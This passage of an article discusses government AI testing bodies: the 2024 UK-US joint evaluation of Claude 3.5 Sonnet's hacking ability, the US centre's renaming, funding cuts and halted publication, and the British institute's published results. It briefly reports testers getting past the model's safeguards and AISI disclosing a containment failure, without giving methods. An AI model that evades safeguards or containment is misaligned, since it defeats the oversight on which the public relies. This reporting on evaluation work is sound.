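Government testers avoid some of these problems, because taxpayers pay them and no developer appoints their staff. They can also work with classified information, which matters for tests on weapons. Britain and the United States set up institutes for this purpose, and in November 2024 the institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90 percent of the non-expert hacking tasks but only 36 percent of those at apprentice level. The institutes also reported that their testers got past the model's safeguards.

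The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is a division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director of CAISSI.

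CAISSI still tests models but no longer publishes its assessments. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out President Trump's executive order on testing, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. Officials also had it remove its announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and by November the centre had not resumed publishing them.

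The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either view could be right, but outsiders can't tell without published results. The government has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

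Secrecy can be justified for the details of an attack. A confidential test can still be useful, because the developer can fix a flaw that the government reports to it privately, but it doesn't help customers compare models or courts decide whether a company's public claims were true. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role remains for government testing if companies are also supposed to hire their own evaluators. Government testers could check those evaluators' work, although CAISI would need more staff and would have to start publishing again.

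AISI is in a better position because it has more money, and it has published unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra and disclosed its own containment failure. Its weakness is that developers submit models voluntarily, so a company that disliked one report could refuse to provide the next model.
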